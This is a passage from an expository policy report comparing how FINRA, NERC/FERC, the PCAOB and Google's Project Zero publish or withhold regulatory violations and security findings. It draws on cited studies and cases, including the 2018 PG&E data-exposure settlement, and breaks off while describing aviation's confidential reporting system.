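The largest study of these records is *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) by the economists Egan, Matvos and Seru. They used BrokerCheck to follow all of the roughly 1.2 million advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They counted six kinds of entry as misconduct, including settled customer disputes, regulatory sanctions and dismissals after allegations. This category is broader than violations, since a firm may settle with a customer to save legal costs.

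About 7 percent of advisers had a misconduct record. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so a customer who looked up the record would learn something useful.

Employers do respond to misconduct. About 48 percent of advisers left their firm within a year of misconduct, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. Of those who left after misconduct, 44 percent found another job in the industry within a year, compared with 52 percent of other leavers.

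The departures show that firms react to misconduct, but not necessarily to its publication. An adviser's own firm often handles the complaint or pays the settlement, so it would know about the misconduct without BrokerCheck. A new employer is more likely to rely on the record, yet the difference in hiring was only eight percentage points. The firms that hired these advisers also tended to pay less and to have more misconduct among their existing staff. A bad record seems to affect where advisers work more than whether they find work.

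The evidence on customers is less direct, because Egan and his colleagues could not observe who had looked up an adviser. Misconduct was more common at firms that serve ordinary investors, and in counties with older, richer and less educated populations. They suggest that some firms cater to customers who do not check advisers' records, while others compete on their reputations. Every adviser's record in the study was public, so the results cannot show how much better or worse advisers would behave if the records were private.

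### Expungement

A broker who thinks an entry is wrong can dispute it with FINRA, which asks the organization that reported the information to confirm it. If the organization confirms it or no longer exists, FINRA leaves the entry unchanged, and the broker cannot appeal. Brokers cannot use this procedure to argue that a customer's allegation was false.

Brokers who want a customer dispute deleted from their record need expungement. A broker normally has to persuade arbitrators that the claim was false or clearly mistaken, or that the broker was not involved, and then have a court confirm the award. Expungement does not apply to FINRA's own disciplinary decisions.

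In *Deleting Misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) analyzed more than 6,000 expungement requests and found that brokers who had won an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. The deleted entries evidently contained information that customers and employers could have used.

This does not prove that the deleted complaints were true. Brokers who sell risky products to many small investors may attract more complaints than the average broker, both justified and unjustified. But if arbitrators deleted only baseless complaints, we would expect these brokers to look more like other brokers afterward. The requests also suggest that the records matter, because brokers probably wouldn't pay lawyers to remove entries they thought nobody read.

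Some brokers sought expungement by bringing a case against their own firm, which had little reason to oppose them. Since October 2023, FINRA has sent such requests to three specially trained arbitrators who must all agree, and state regulators may take part. Honigsberg and Jacob's data predate this reform, so their result may overstate how much useful information expungement removes today.

Some commenters on FINRA's arbitration system continue to push for easier deletion, asking it to remove demonstrably false complaints without formal expungement, according to Bressler's *FINRA Seeks Feedback on Modernizing Its Arbitration Forum*. Others want to protect firms from defamation claims over what they write when a broker leaves. A firm that fears such a claim may write less, which would make the public record less informative, though it is unclear from the comments how often this happens.

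### Settlements and informal outcomes

In July 2025 FINRA asked a law professor and a former SEC commissioner to review its enforcement program. Eckert and Paredes (2026) report in *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* that firms resolve the overwhelming majority of their disciplinary cases by negotiating with FINRA's staff. FINRA's practice is to let them settle without admitting or denying the findings.

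A published settlement is therefore an account that both sides could accept, and no hearing panel has tested it. Eckert and Paredes caution against treating one like a judge's opinion. They also note that a firm may find it impractical to fight, because it must go through a hearing, appeals within FINRA and an appeal to the SEC before it can reach a federal court. A firm may settle to limit the damaging detail on the public record, but it may equally want to save time and legal fees. The review offers no way to separate these motives.

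Names and labels can also mislead readers who lack context. In cases about other rules, FINRA often adds a charge under Rule 2010, which requires "high standards of commercial honor." Eckert and Paredes want FINRA to limit this practice because customers may infer that a firm behaved unethically when it made only a technical error. They also recommend letting firms publish a statement of mitigating factors with their settlements. This would give readers more context, although each firm would be writing in its own defense.

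FINRA publishes only formal cases, so firms have a reason to resolve problems informally. One law firm's guide, JD Supra's *What Should You Expect, Do, and NOT Do During a FINRA Investigation?*, advises brokers to act early for the best chance of a "favorable and confidential resolution." This advice shows that the incentive exists, but not that FINRA's staff give way to it.

The formal stage also affects behavior before it begins. Eckert and Paredes observe that when enforcement staff join a routine examination, the firm may feel it has to hire outside lawyers and treat the matter as a fight. They recommend that enforcement staff generally stay out of meetings with firms until FINRA has formally referred a case. INPO fears a similar change if its evaluations become public. But firms at FINRA face fines and suspensions as well as publicity, so their caution cannot be attributed to publicity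 alone.

FINRA is resolving, or preparing to resolve, more problems before they reach the public stage. In one pilot program, it may delay investigating a firm that has reported its own violation until the firm completes an internal review. FINRA's enforcement chief, St. Louis, writes in *Enhancing Our Enforcement Program* that a full investigation may be unnecessary if the firm then fixes the problem. FINRA can still investigate later, and it does not consider the pilot suitable when investors are still being harmed.

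Eckert and Paredes recommend going further, by using Rapid Remediation more widely and expanding the minor-violation plan to cover more rules and allow fines above the present $2,500 limit. They propose these changes for speed and better use of staff, not to spare firms publicity. But minor-violation letters fall outside Rule 8313, so a larger plan would move some named cases out of the public database unless FINRA also changed that rule.

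The review bases these recommendations on interviews and its authors' judgment, without analyzing FINRA's case files. Readers outside FINRA therefore can't tell from it how many violations are already resolved privately, or whether any of those are serious.

As a partial remedy, Eckert and Paredes suggest that FINRA publish the number and types of problems that firms resolve through Rapid Remediation and similar programs. FINRA's chief executive welcomed the recommendations on June 30, 2026, without committing to each one. If FINRA also published totals for Cautionary Actions and minor-violation letters, outsiders could better judge whether a fall in public cases meant fewer violations or more private outcomes.

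## Publishing violations with security details removed: NERC

NERC names the companies that break ordinary reliability rules, much as FINRA names brokers. But for ten years, when a company broke NERC's cybersecurity rules, it published many details of the violation and hid the company's name. In 2019 NERC and FERC staff proposed naming the company and hiding the details, but a year later they decided to publish neither.

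| | Company's name | Standard and penalty | Details of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violations | Published | Published | Published |
| Cybersecurity violations, July 2010 to September 2020 | Withheld | Published | Largely published |
| Staff proposal for cybersecurity violations, August 2019 | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Cybersecurity violations since September 2020 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

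### From violation to penalty

A case usually begins when one of NERC's regional organizations finds a violation in an audit or the company reports one. The regional organization must promptly give FERC, through NERC, the company's name, the standard in question and the date of the violation. FERC's regulation, *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (eCFR), keeps an alleged violation nonpublic until NERC files a notice of penalty or the company admits the violation or settles.

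The notice must name the company and each standard it violated, set out the facts, state the penalty and include the record of the case. NERC sends the company a copy when it files the notice with FERC. The company then has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, and FERC can also start one itself. If neither acts, the penalty takes effect on the 31st day.

An ordinary violation therefore becomes public about a month before the penalty is final. Unlike a FINRA complaint, the notice comes after NERC has reached a conclusion, and sometimes after a settlement.

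NERC uses shorter forms for less serious cases. Each month it files a spreadsheet notice of penalty, which lists many violations in one table. If NERC imposes no penalty, it can file a "find, fix, track and report" entry, as FERC (2021) explained in a court motion. A second track without penalties, the compliance exception, also covers low-risk problems. Michael Mabee, a retired Army sergeant major who blogs about grid security, has spent years trying to learn who violates the cybersecurity rules. In *FERC White Paper*, Mabee (2019) complained that the public has great difficulty finding and analyzing cases on these two tracks.

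Companies can appear by name even when the case is small. The consultancy Certrec lists a spreadsheet notice against the Louisiana Energy & Power Authority and a $90,000 penalty against Constellation. RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)* includes a $1.25 million settlement with Entergy and a settlement in which Luminant paid nothing.

### Why cybersecurity violations are different

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards cover cybersecurity and the physical security of important equipment. FERC approved the first version in January 2008. A company can violate the standards by leaving a network open to attackers, but also by missing a training deadline or keeping an incomplete visitor log.

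Two of FERC's rules allow it to keep such violations secret. One of them, the enforcement regulation, makes the outcome of a case nonpublic if the case relates to a "Cybersecurity Incident" or if publicity would jeopardize the security of the grid, unless FERC directs otherwise. A Cybersecurity Incident is a malicious or suspicious event that disrupts, or was an attempt to disrupt, essential computer systems. Most paperwork violations, such as completing a training course late, don't meet that definition, so they can be kept secret under this regulation only if publicity would jeopardize the grid's security.

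When FERC wrote this regulation in 2006, it reasoned that even naming a company with a vulnerable system could help attackers choose a target. But it expected secrecy to apply only in limited situations.

The other rule protects critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII), which includes specific engineering, vulnerability or design details about critical infrastructure that could help someone plan an attack. Congress exempted CEII from the Freedom of Information Act in 2015. This exemption is separate from the one for business information that protected INPO's reports. A CEII designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it. When a designation lapses, the information stays nonpublic until a FERC official decides to release it.

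When NERC claims that material is CEII, FERC staff keep it out of public view and decide whether it qualifies only if somebody asks for it. According to FERC's *Notice of White Paper* (2019), nobody asked for the name of a cybersecurity violator until 2018. By then the names had been hidden for eight years, and FERC had not ruled on any of NERC's claims. A disclosure rule that accepts claims of sensitivity until someone challenges them will probably leave many unchecked.

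### Details without names

On July 6, 2010, NERC filed cybersecurity notices in two versions, and the public version called the violator an "unidentified registered entity." FERC staff regard these as NERC's first notices under the cybersecurity standards, but Mabee maintains that NERC had named such violators earlier. *Reply Comments of Michael Mabee* (2019) quotes the electricity trade associations' explanation that the violator's name combined with details of the violation counted as CEII.

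NERC made one exception and named the Southwestern Power Administration, a federal agency, because the agency argued that FERC could not fine it, and nobody could follow that dispute without knowing which agency was involved.

The public versions were often detailed. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* summarizes a December 2010 notice about a company that assessed two security patches one day late because its software had overlooked them. In another case, NERC disclosed that the equipment at a company's cyber control center had a single outside link and said where the link led.

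Other companies could learn from these accounts without knowing whom they concerned. The law firm Crowell & Moring's digest, *Delayed Self-Report and Poor Internal Controls Lead to Greater Penalties*, traces 13 months of missing patches partly to an incorrect software setting. The company had reported itself, but too late to receive credit. A compliance manager elsewhere could check for the same setting and would have a reason to report sooner.

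### The February 2018 notice

On February 28, 2018, NERC filed a notice against an unnamed company in the western region. A contractor had copied some of the company's data to its own network, where anyone on the internet could open part of it without a password. NERC (2018) reported that this part held more than 30,000 records about the company's equipment, including network addresses and server names. Records tied to critical systems stayed exposed for 70 days. The data also included usernames and cryptographic information that could help an attacker work out passwords.

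An outside security researcher found the data and alerted the company. The company agreed to pay $2.7 million without admitting or denying the violations.

NERC also published a good deal about the company's defenses. It disclosed that three firewalls stood between the outside network and the critical systems, that the company used simple usernames similar to the exposed ones, and that the affected servers included systems controlling access to control centers and substations. The regional organization could not rule out that someone else had kept a copy of the data.

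Once NERC had published these details, the utility's name became sensitive too, because without it an attacker would not know where to use them. The name alone would reveal only that the utility had broken a rule about protecting data. With both, an attacker would know which company to study, what its usernames looked like and that a copy of its equipment records might be in circulation.

The notice omitted the company's name but gave the region, the size of the penalty and an unusual set of facts, and reporters soon speculated that the company was the California utility PG&E. FERC refused Mabee's request for the name, but he appealed, and on August 24, 2018, FERC confirmed that it was PG&E.

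It is unclear how much this helped attackers. Anyone who had downloaded the records may already have worked out whose they were. PG&E had finished its repairs before NERC filed the notice, and the settlement required it to restrict the reuse of old passwords. Still, a description of a company's defenses can remain useful to attackers after the company has fixed one leak.

### Mabee's requests for the names

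In three requests between December 2018 and August 2019, Mabee asked for the violators' names in 253 of the 255 dockets where NERC had withheld them. He counted almost 1,500 unidentified entities in the 255 dockets, but the number of separate companies is smaller because PG&E alone appeared at least three times.

FERC staff reviewed each docket separately, asking whether the violator's name, added to what NERC had already published, would help someone plan an attack. They were willing to release a name if the violation concerned, for example, an administrative requirement that no longer applied. In a *Joint Status Report* (2020), Mabee and FERC told a federal court that FERC had processed 22 dockets by January 2020, releasing nine names and withholding 13. Mabee (2025), in *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee*, put the totals at 141 names released and 1,349 withheld.

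Some of these decisions seem to follow no consistent principle. Mabee compares two notices that NERC filed on the same day in 2010 under the same standard on staff training and access. One company had fixed its problem by removing former employees' access and changing how its personnel and badge systems exchanged data. The other had trained staff and improved its records of training and background checks. FERC released the first company's name in 2019 but refused to release the second's in 2021, although the published details of the second case look less useful to an attacker.

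FERC's task was difficult partly because NERC had published the details of these violations years earlier and could not take them back, so FERC could only decide whether to add the violator's name. For a new violation, a reviewer can also choose which details to publish with the name.

NERC began redacting more heavily in 2019. In a May notice of a $1 million penalty, NERC (2019) removed the company's name along with its region, size, vendors, facilities and registered functions. It also removed audit dates, because readers could match them with the regional organizations' published schedules.

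NERC asked FERC to protect the security details for five years but most of the identifying information, including the company's name, for only three. It expected that within three years, further monitoring and repairs would make the company less vulnerable and so reduce the risk of naming it.

### The August 2019 proposal

In June 2019 FERC discussed the secrecy of these notices at a public conference, and a House subcommittee questioned the agency about it the next month. LaFleur (2019), in *Statement of Commissioner LaFleur*, called the subject increasingly controversial. On August 27, FERC and NERC staff published a joint white paper proposing a new format for cybersecurity cases.

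Each filing would have a public cover letter with three facts:

- the company's name
- the standard it violated, but not the specific requirement within that standard
- the amount of the penalty

A confidential attachment would describe the violation, the repairs and any weaknesses in the company's systems. NERC would file only after the company had finished its repairs, and could still ask FERC to withhold a name in an exceptional case. The format would also apply to the lighter tracks, but not to notices NERC had already filed.

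Staff accepted that naming a company might lead hackers to scan its systems or send its employees fraudulent emails, but they did not think the cover letter would reveal enough for an informed attack. They also expected fewer accidental disclosures, because NERC would no longer have to redact a long document line by line. Under the existing format, one employee's leak or a good guess based on minor details could link a company to a full account of its weaknesses.

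### Arguments in the comments

FERC received 77 sets of comments from utilities, trade groups, private citizens and government bodies. Companies subject to NERC's rules and their trade associations argued that publishing even the three facts could make targeted cyberattacks more frequent and more successful. The Department of Energy (2019) generally supported the proposal, though it considered security and transparency difficult to balance.

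Mabee welcomed the publication of names but thought the proposal hid too much. NERC's standard on system security management, for instance, covers several different kinds of failure. In its May 2019 notice, NERC had cited one company under that standard for poor control of network ports, patches, malicious software, shared accounts and event logs. A reader who saw only the standard's title would not know which of these failures had occurred. Mabee wanted NERC to publish the specific requirement, a risk rating and a short description in plain English.

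He also warned that companies might delay their repairs, perhaps for years, to put off being named, since the proposal would not name them until the repairs were finished. Staff expected little delay because companies usually finish their repairs before NERC files a notice. But companies did so when NERC was hiding their names, which is weak evidence of what they would do once finishing a repair led to publicity.

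Mabee proposed publishing the dates each violation was discovered and fixed. This would let outsiders see afterward whether a company had been slow. But a company could still postpone its first appearance in the record. Preventing that would require a deadline for publication, whether or not the repair was complete.

Resilient Societies (2019), a group that campaigns on grid security, argued that secrecy hid repeat violations. NERC had penalized PG&E $98,500 in 2014, $1.125 million in 2016 and $2.7 million in 2018, each time for violations of cybersecurity and other standards. The public could connect the three cases only through Mabee's requests and reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The 2018 notice described the violations as the company's first under the standards concerned. Readers who did not know the company's name could not look up its earlier penalties.

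### The September 2020 reversal

In September 2020, FERC and NERC staff abandoned the proposal in a second white paper. They would treat all filings about cybersecurity violations as CEII and keep them entirely nonpublic, and NERC would stop posting redacted versions. Morgan Lewis' *FERC and NERC Staff Change Course on Disclosure of CIP Violators* (2020) attributes the change to strong opposition from the regulated companies.

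Utility Dive reported that staff had concluded the comments demonstrated a security risk. A FERC spokesperson said the law relies mainly on the prospect of large penalties, rather than public scrutiny, to make companies comply. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, the consumer group that had earlier sought INPO's reports, called the decision "a complete 180".

Slocum pointed out that nobody had reported a surge in attacks on PG&E or Duke Energy after the press named them. This is weak evidence against the industry's prediction, because it concerns only two companies and utilities may not announce every attack. Utility Dive's account of the second white paper also mentions no attack that followed the release of a name. In 2019 the staff had considered the danger of extra hacking and judged it acceptable, so they seem to have changed their minds because of the comments.

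Mabee argues that a company's name is of little use to attackers, because NERC already publishes a registry of the companies it regulates. In December 2024 the registry listed 1,744 companies, with the function each performs. But it does not show which of them have had weak security, and an attacker might learn that from a recent penalty. This information should become less useful as the company repairs its systems and NERC checks them again, which is why NERC requested only three years of secrecy for a name.

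There is therefore a reasonable case for withholding technical details, and some names for a time, but a much weaker one for withholding every name and penalty indefinitely. The 2019 proposal withheld the technical details, which already dealt with the danger of someone connecting them to a name.

### What the public lost

The public had rarely known the violators' names, so the main loss in 2020 was the redacted notices. These had shown how serious each violation was, how large the penalty was and how the company fixed the problem. Other companies lost a public source of lessons, though FERC and NERC staff had promised in 2019 to keep sharing them with the industry.

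The loss also weakens FERC's argument that penalties are enough. Outsiders could once compare a small fine for late paperwork with the $2.7 million penalty for PG&E's exposed data. They can no longer see individual penalties, so they can't judge whether NERC's penalties are large enough to make a company take security seriously.

Customers also have a financial interest. Slocum says utilities recover nearly all their spending on cybersecurity through customers' bills, and Mabee says some have asked to recover the penalties too. Someone who wants to challenge such a charge needs to know that the utility broke the rules.

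NERC's secrecy has sometimes covered violations unrelated to cybersecurity. Mabee found four dockets from 2010 to 2012 in which NERC combined cybersecurity violations with failures to keep trees away from power lines, and withheld the companies' names for both. NERC could have avoided this by filing the two kinds separately.

### Whether aggregate reports fill the gap

The public still gets some general information about cybersecurity compliance. In October 2026 FERC staff published lessons from that year's cybersecurity audits. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the auditors found new power generation operating before its owners had registered it, as well as affiliates and vendors controlling generation at several sites. They also raised the question of what access companies give to AI tools. NERC also publishes an annual report on its compliance work. ReliabilityFirst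 told companies in its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter March 2026* (2026) that the report for 2025 was available.

Reports of this kind can give other companies much of what they learned from the redacted notices. A utility can check its own contracts for excessive vendor control without knowing which company had that problem. But a list of lessons does not identify a company that keeps breaking the same rule, or show whether its penalties rise.

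Totals can also help outsiders judge the enforcer without exposing any company. Alberta's market regulator reports in its *MSA Compliance Review 2025* that cybersecurity and related security standards accounted for most of its cases under the province's reliability standards and 83 percent of the penalties paid. NERC could publish similar figures each year, along with the number of repeat violators and the usual time between discovery and repair. These figures would give an attacker very little help, but customers would learn about their own utility only if someone eventually released names.

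### The practice in 2025 and 2026

NERC still publishes ordinary violations. In January 2025, FERC let a $150,000 penalty stand after a monthly spreadsheet notice listed 22 violations of standards on how much power a piece of equipment can safely carry, RTO Insider reported. There is no sign that FERC or NERC has relaxed the 2020 policy on cybersecurity violations.

FERC has not written that policy into its enforcement regulation. In June 2026 the regulation still required every notice of penalty to name the company and limited secrecy to outcomes that relate to an incident or would endanger the grid if made public. FERC and NERC could therefore return to something like the 2019 format without changing the regulation.

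Mabee sued FERC in 2019 to obtain the older names, and the case was still open in January 2025. FERC (2024) said it had given him everything the law required. Mabee replied that every violation still in dispute had been fixed more than five years earlier, and most of them more than ten. He also found no record that FERC had formally designated the names as CEII, or that NERC had asked to renew the protection after five years.

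## Publishing after a delay: audit inspections and software flaws

NERC's cybersecurity cases have no set date for becoming public. Two other systems fix the delay in advance. US inspectors of audit firms give a firm 12 months to repair weak quality controls before they publish their criticism. A Google team that looks for software flaws gives the maker 90 days to fix them before it publishes the details.

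### The public and private parts of an audit inspection

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of Enron and other companies. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit public companies, the largest every year and the others at least every three years. It must publish a report on each inspection.

The public part covers individual audits. Its most serious category, Part I.A, lists audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The client's accounts may still have been correct, but investors could not rely on the audit as evidence of that. The public part also covers lesser breaches of auditing standards and possible lapses in the firm's independence from its clients.

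Part II criticizes firm-wide quality controls, such as the training, supervision and internal checks that should keep all the firm's audits sound. The act forbids the PCAOB from publishing these criticisms unless the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) warns readers not to infer from the public findings that Part II contains any criticism.

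The delay keeps useful information about audits from investors. *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms' Quality Control System Deficiencies*, a study using the PCAOB's own inspection data, linked deficiencies in firms' quality control to lower audit quality.

### How a criticism becomes public

1. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to dispute it before the board. Once the board issues the final report, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, for a review.
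2. The PCAOB publishes the public part. The 12 months run from the date on the report.
3. The firm sends evidence of its repairs to the PCAOB's director of inspections. In 2024 firms submitted two drafts on average and received staff comments on them.
4. The director tells the firm what he or she will recommend, and the board decides.
5. If the board is dissatisfied, the firm can ask the SEC to review that decision in private.
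6. Unless the SEC objects, the PCAOB publishes the original criticism.

Publication doesn't mean the firm still has the problem. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explains that the decision covers only the firm's efforts during the 12 months, not later repairs.

A firm has 12 months to fix a problem, but the board has no deadline for deciding whether the firm has done so. In slides for a 2026 advisory meeting, PCAOB staff wrote that the board has taken between four months and three years after the 12 months to decide. In their example, inspectors visit a firm in mid-2025 and the firm's 12 months end in March 2027. If the board then took three years, investors would learn of the problem more than four and a half years after the inspection. Staff have proposed a goal of four to nine months for the decision.

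### What counts as a fix

A firm can satisfy the board without having solved the problem, but it must show "substantial, good-faith progress", according to the PCAOB's *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan*. Staff look at whether the firm made a meaningful change, whether the change addresses the criticism, and how well the firm designed it, carried it out and checked its effects.

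The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations* gives examples from 34 firms. New compulsory templates tended to pass, especially when combined with training and monitoring. Repeating an old training course tended to fail. A course for the partners who give audits a second review also failed, and only two of the seven partners had attended it.

Staff also found that a strong repair could pass even if later inspections went badly, and that a weak one could not pass even if they went well. This is partly reasonable, because new controls may take more than a year to improve a firm's audits. But it means a firm can keep a criticism private while its audits are still poor.

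In 2024 the board made decisions on 101 inspection reports. The firm satisfied the board on every criticism in about 66 percent of them and failed on at least one in the other 34 percent, so the threat of publication is not enough to make every firm act in time. The present board has continued to publish criticisms, with one release in March 2026 and two more on September 1.

Some large firms have had the same failings year after year. In February 2025 the PCAOB published a criticism from its 2021 inspection of Deloitte, one of the Big Four audit firms. Deloitte's own checks in 2020 had found that 20 percent of the partners and principals it sampled, and 33 percent of the managing directors and managers, had not reported financial relationships as its policy required. Inspectors had raised the same problem in each of the three previous years, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes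 Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues for Fourth Year*. Grant Thornton, another large firm, failed for the fourth year running on its testing of clients' controls and its supervision of audits.

The PCAOB released criticisms of nine other firms at the same time. Its inspection reports on those firms were dated February to November 2022, so the 12 months each firm had to address the criticisms had ended between 15 and 23 months before the release.

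### What happened to firms and clients

Clients of audit firms may know about the criticisms long before the public does. *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information* (Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich, 2018) found that clients did not react to the release itself, but that the firms had lost market share earlier. This is probably because a firm may discuss Part II with a client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, while ordinary investors have no similar access. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that committee chairs have told the PCAOB they value such discussions.

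Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau (2018), in *No news is bad news*, studied annually inspected firms from 2007 to 2015. They measured changes from the earliest date on which the PCAOB could have published Part II, though the actual releases came one to four years later than expected. After the earliest possible date, the firms' audit fees fell and their clients' financial reporting improved. Fees rose three years after the actual release.

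This suggests that the prospect of publication can push a firm to improve. However, the study period includes the 2008 financial crisis, which may also have affected fees and accounts. The firms were also responding to the inspections and the public findings, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the 12-month rule alone.

Publication may matter more for small firms. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) examined 158 released reports from 2004 to 2012 on US firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years. The number of published deficiencies affected firms' decisions to give up their registration. Most dismissals by clients and resignations by firms happened within a year of the release.

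### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB has lost some of its independence since 2025. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate dropped that provision. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* describes how the SEC then removed four of the five board members and cut the budget. *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the new board eased its standard for firms' quality controls in September 2026.

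None of this repeals the 12-month rule, which only Congress can change. But the board decides what counts as satisfactory, and the SEC can overrule it in private.

The public findings have already raised doubts. The share of inspected Big Four audits that the PCAOB placed in its most serious category fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), an essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds of the last drop being due to chance at 1 in 14,000. Its author suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after private challenges from the firms, but acknowledges that this is speculation. Better auditing could explain at least part of the fall, but outsiders can't tell because the challenges are secret.

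The board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspections to focus more on quality controls. If they do, more findings will start out private. PCAOB staff have suggested a severity scale for findings. They are also considering what else they could legally publish when a firm fails to fix a problem, and whether to issue the public and private parts on different dates. These are ideas for discussion, and the board has not adopted them.

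### Ninety days to fix a software flaw

Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, sets a 90-day deadline and states it in the first report to the maker. It publishes the details 30 days after the maker releases a fix, or on day 90 if there is no fix by then. A flaw fixed on day 20 becomes public on day 50.

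Without a deadline, a software maker can easily put off fixing a flaw, because it pays for the repair while its customers suffer most of the harm from an attack. Meanwhile, attackers may find the flaw on their own. A deadline gives the maker a reason to act, because it knows that Project Zero can publish an unfixed flaw without its consent, for both customers and attackers to read.

Of the flaws Project Zero reported, software makers were fixing 97.7 percent within the deadline by 2020, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy*. There is no comparison group of flaws reported without a deadline, so the figure does not show how many the makers would have fixed anyway.

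Project Zero allows a few exceptions:

- A maker that will have a fix ready within 14 days of the deadline can ask for a grace period. Google added this in 2015, after Project Zero had published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products that were still without a fix, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) recounts. Under the original terms, the maker had to name the day on which it would release the fix.
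- If the repair will take more than 104 days in total, the maker gets no grace period.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days instead of 90. Secrecy protects users much less once attackers know about the flaw.

In 2021, Project Zero began waiting 30 days after a fix before publishing a flaw's details, to give users time to install the fix (Willis 2021). A flaw remains dangerous to anyone running the old version, and a detailed description makes an attack easier.

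In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of earlier public notice. About a week after reporting a flaw, it now names the maker and product and gives the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. The trial also covers Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws (Willis, 2025).

The early notice is partly for companies that build another maker's code into their own products. These companies may be slow to pass a fix on to their users, and with the notice they know to expect one. The notice also puts pressure on the maker before the deadline. CyberScoop reported that Google says the notice will not help attackers. The security expert Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about the change. Attackers learn which product to examine, but the name alone helps them little because most widely used products contain undiscovered flaws.

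The new notice resembles the format that NERC and FERC staff proposed in 2019, which would have named the company and withheld the details, but Project Zero eventually publishes the details too. It kept its 90-day and 30-day periods in the 2025 trial, and they were still in its policy in June 2026.

| | PCAOB, quality control criticisms | Project Zero, software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | 12 months | 90 days, or 7 if attackers are using the flaw |
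| Early public notice | None | Maker, product and deadline, after about a week |
| If the firm fixes it in time | Stays private | Public 30 days after the fix |
| If the firm does not | Public after the board decides and any SEC review ends | Public at the deadline |
| Extra time | No limit on the board's decision | Up to 14 days |

If a firm fixes a problem, the PCAOB keeps the finding secret permanently, which gives the firm a strong reason to fix it but hides the history from investors. Project Zero publishes whether or not the flaw is fixed, so other makers can learn from it and customers can see how long the repair took. This works because a flaw is far less useful to an attacker once it is fixed. Project Zero's approach would suit a reviewer that keeps findings secret mainly for security, but not one that is trying to spare a firm embarrassment.

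### When a delay works

A delay works only if the firm can fix the problem, someone independent can confirm the fix, and nobody can extend the deadline at will.

Makers can fix most software flaws by changing the code. But some devices no longer receive updates, and publishing a flaw in one of them helps attackers while leaving the owner little choice but to disconnect or replace it. Audit firms may need longer than the 12 months the rule allows. Deloitte, for example, described its work on financial reporting by staff as a "multi-year journey". It is uncertain whether an AI developer can fix a model's dangerous capability at all.

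A software fix is fairly easy to confirm, because the finder can try the original attack on the new version. If the fix is incomplete, Project Zero adds the details to its existing report and does not grant a new deadline, so a maker gains no time by releasing a poor fix. Quality controls can't be tested this way, and much depends on the reviewer's judgment and independence.

A firm can also undermine the check. In a scandal that came to light in 2017, the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect. *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, by McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, reports that more of KPMG's clients left afterward. A reviewer can make lenient decisions easier to spot by publishing each year how many fixes it accepted and rejected, as the PCAOB did for 2024. Outsiders would then know to ask why if the 34 percent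 failure rate dropped sharply under a new board.

Publication can be delayed even when the firm's deadline is fixed. The statute gives audit firms 12 months to address the PCAOB's criticisms, but the board can take years to decide whether they have done so. A new disclosure rule could avoid this by also setting a deadline for the reviewer's decision. If the reviewer missed it, the criticism would become public with a note that the decision was pending.

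A strict deadline also has a drawback, since it will sometimes expose users a few days before a fix is ready, as it did with Apple and Microsoft. Project Zero's grace period is a sensible compromise because it is short and available only when a fix is nearly ready.

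## Evidence on whether secrecy brings candor and publicity deters

INPO relies on secrecy for candor and FINRA relies on publicity for deterrence, but neither has measured the effect. The court case over INPO's reports ended without testimony from plant staff about candor. The studies of brokers and audit firms don't settle the question because they couldn't separate the effect of publicity from that of everything else that follows a bad finding.

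Other industries offer better evidence. US aviation has run a confidential reporting system for 50 years, and economists have studied what happened when government agencies publicized workplace and mine violations more widely. The evidence on deterrence is considerably stronger than that on candor because the deterrence studies have comparison groups.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. All 92 people aboard died. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer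 Skies* (2026).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975, and NASA has run it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report their own mistakes or someone else's. NASA removes anything that could identify the reporter and puts selected reports in a searchable public database. It also alerts whoever could fix a hazard. Reports of crimes or accidents are not protected, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the reporter's name.

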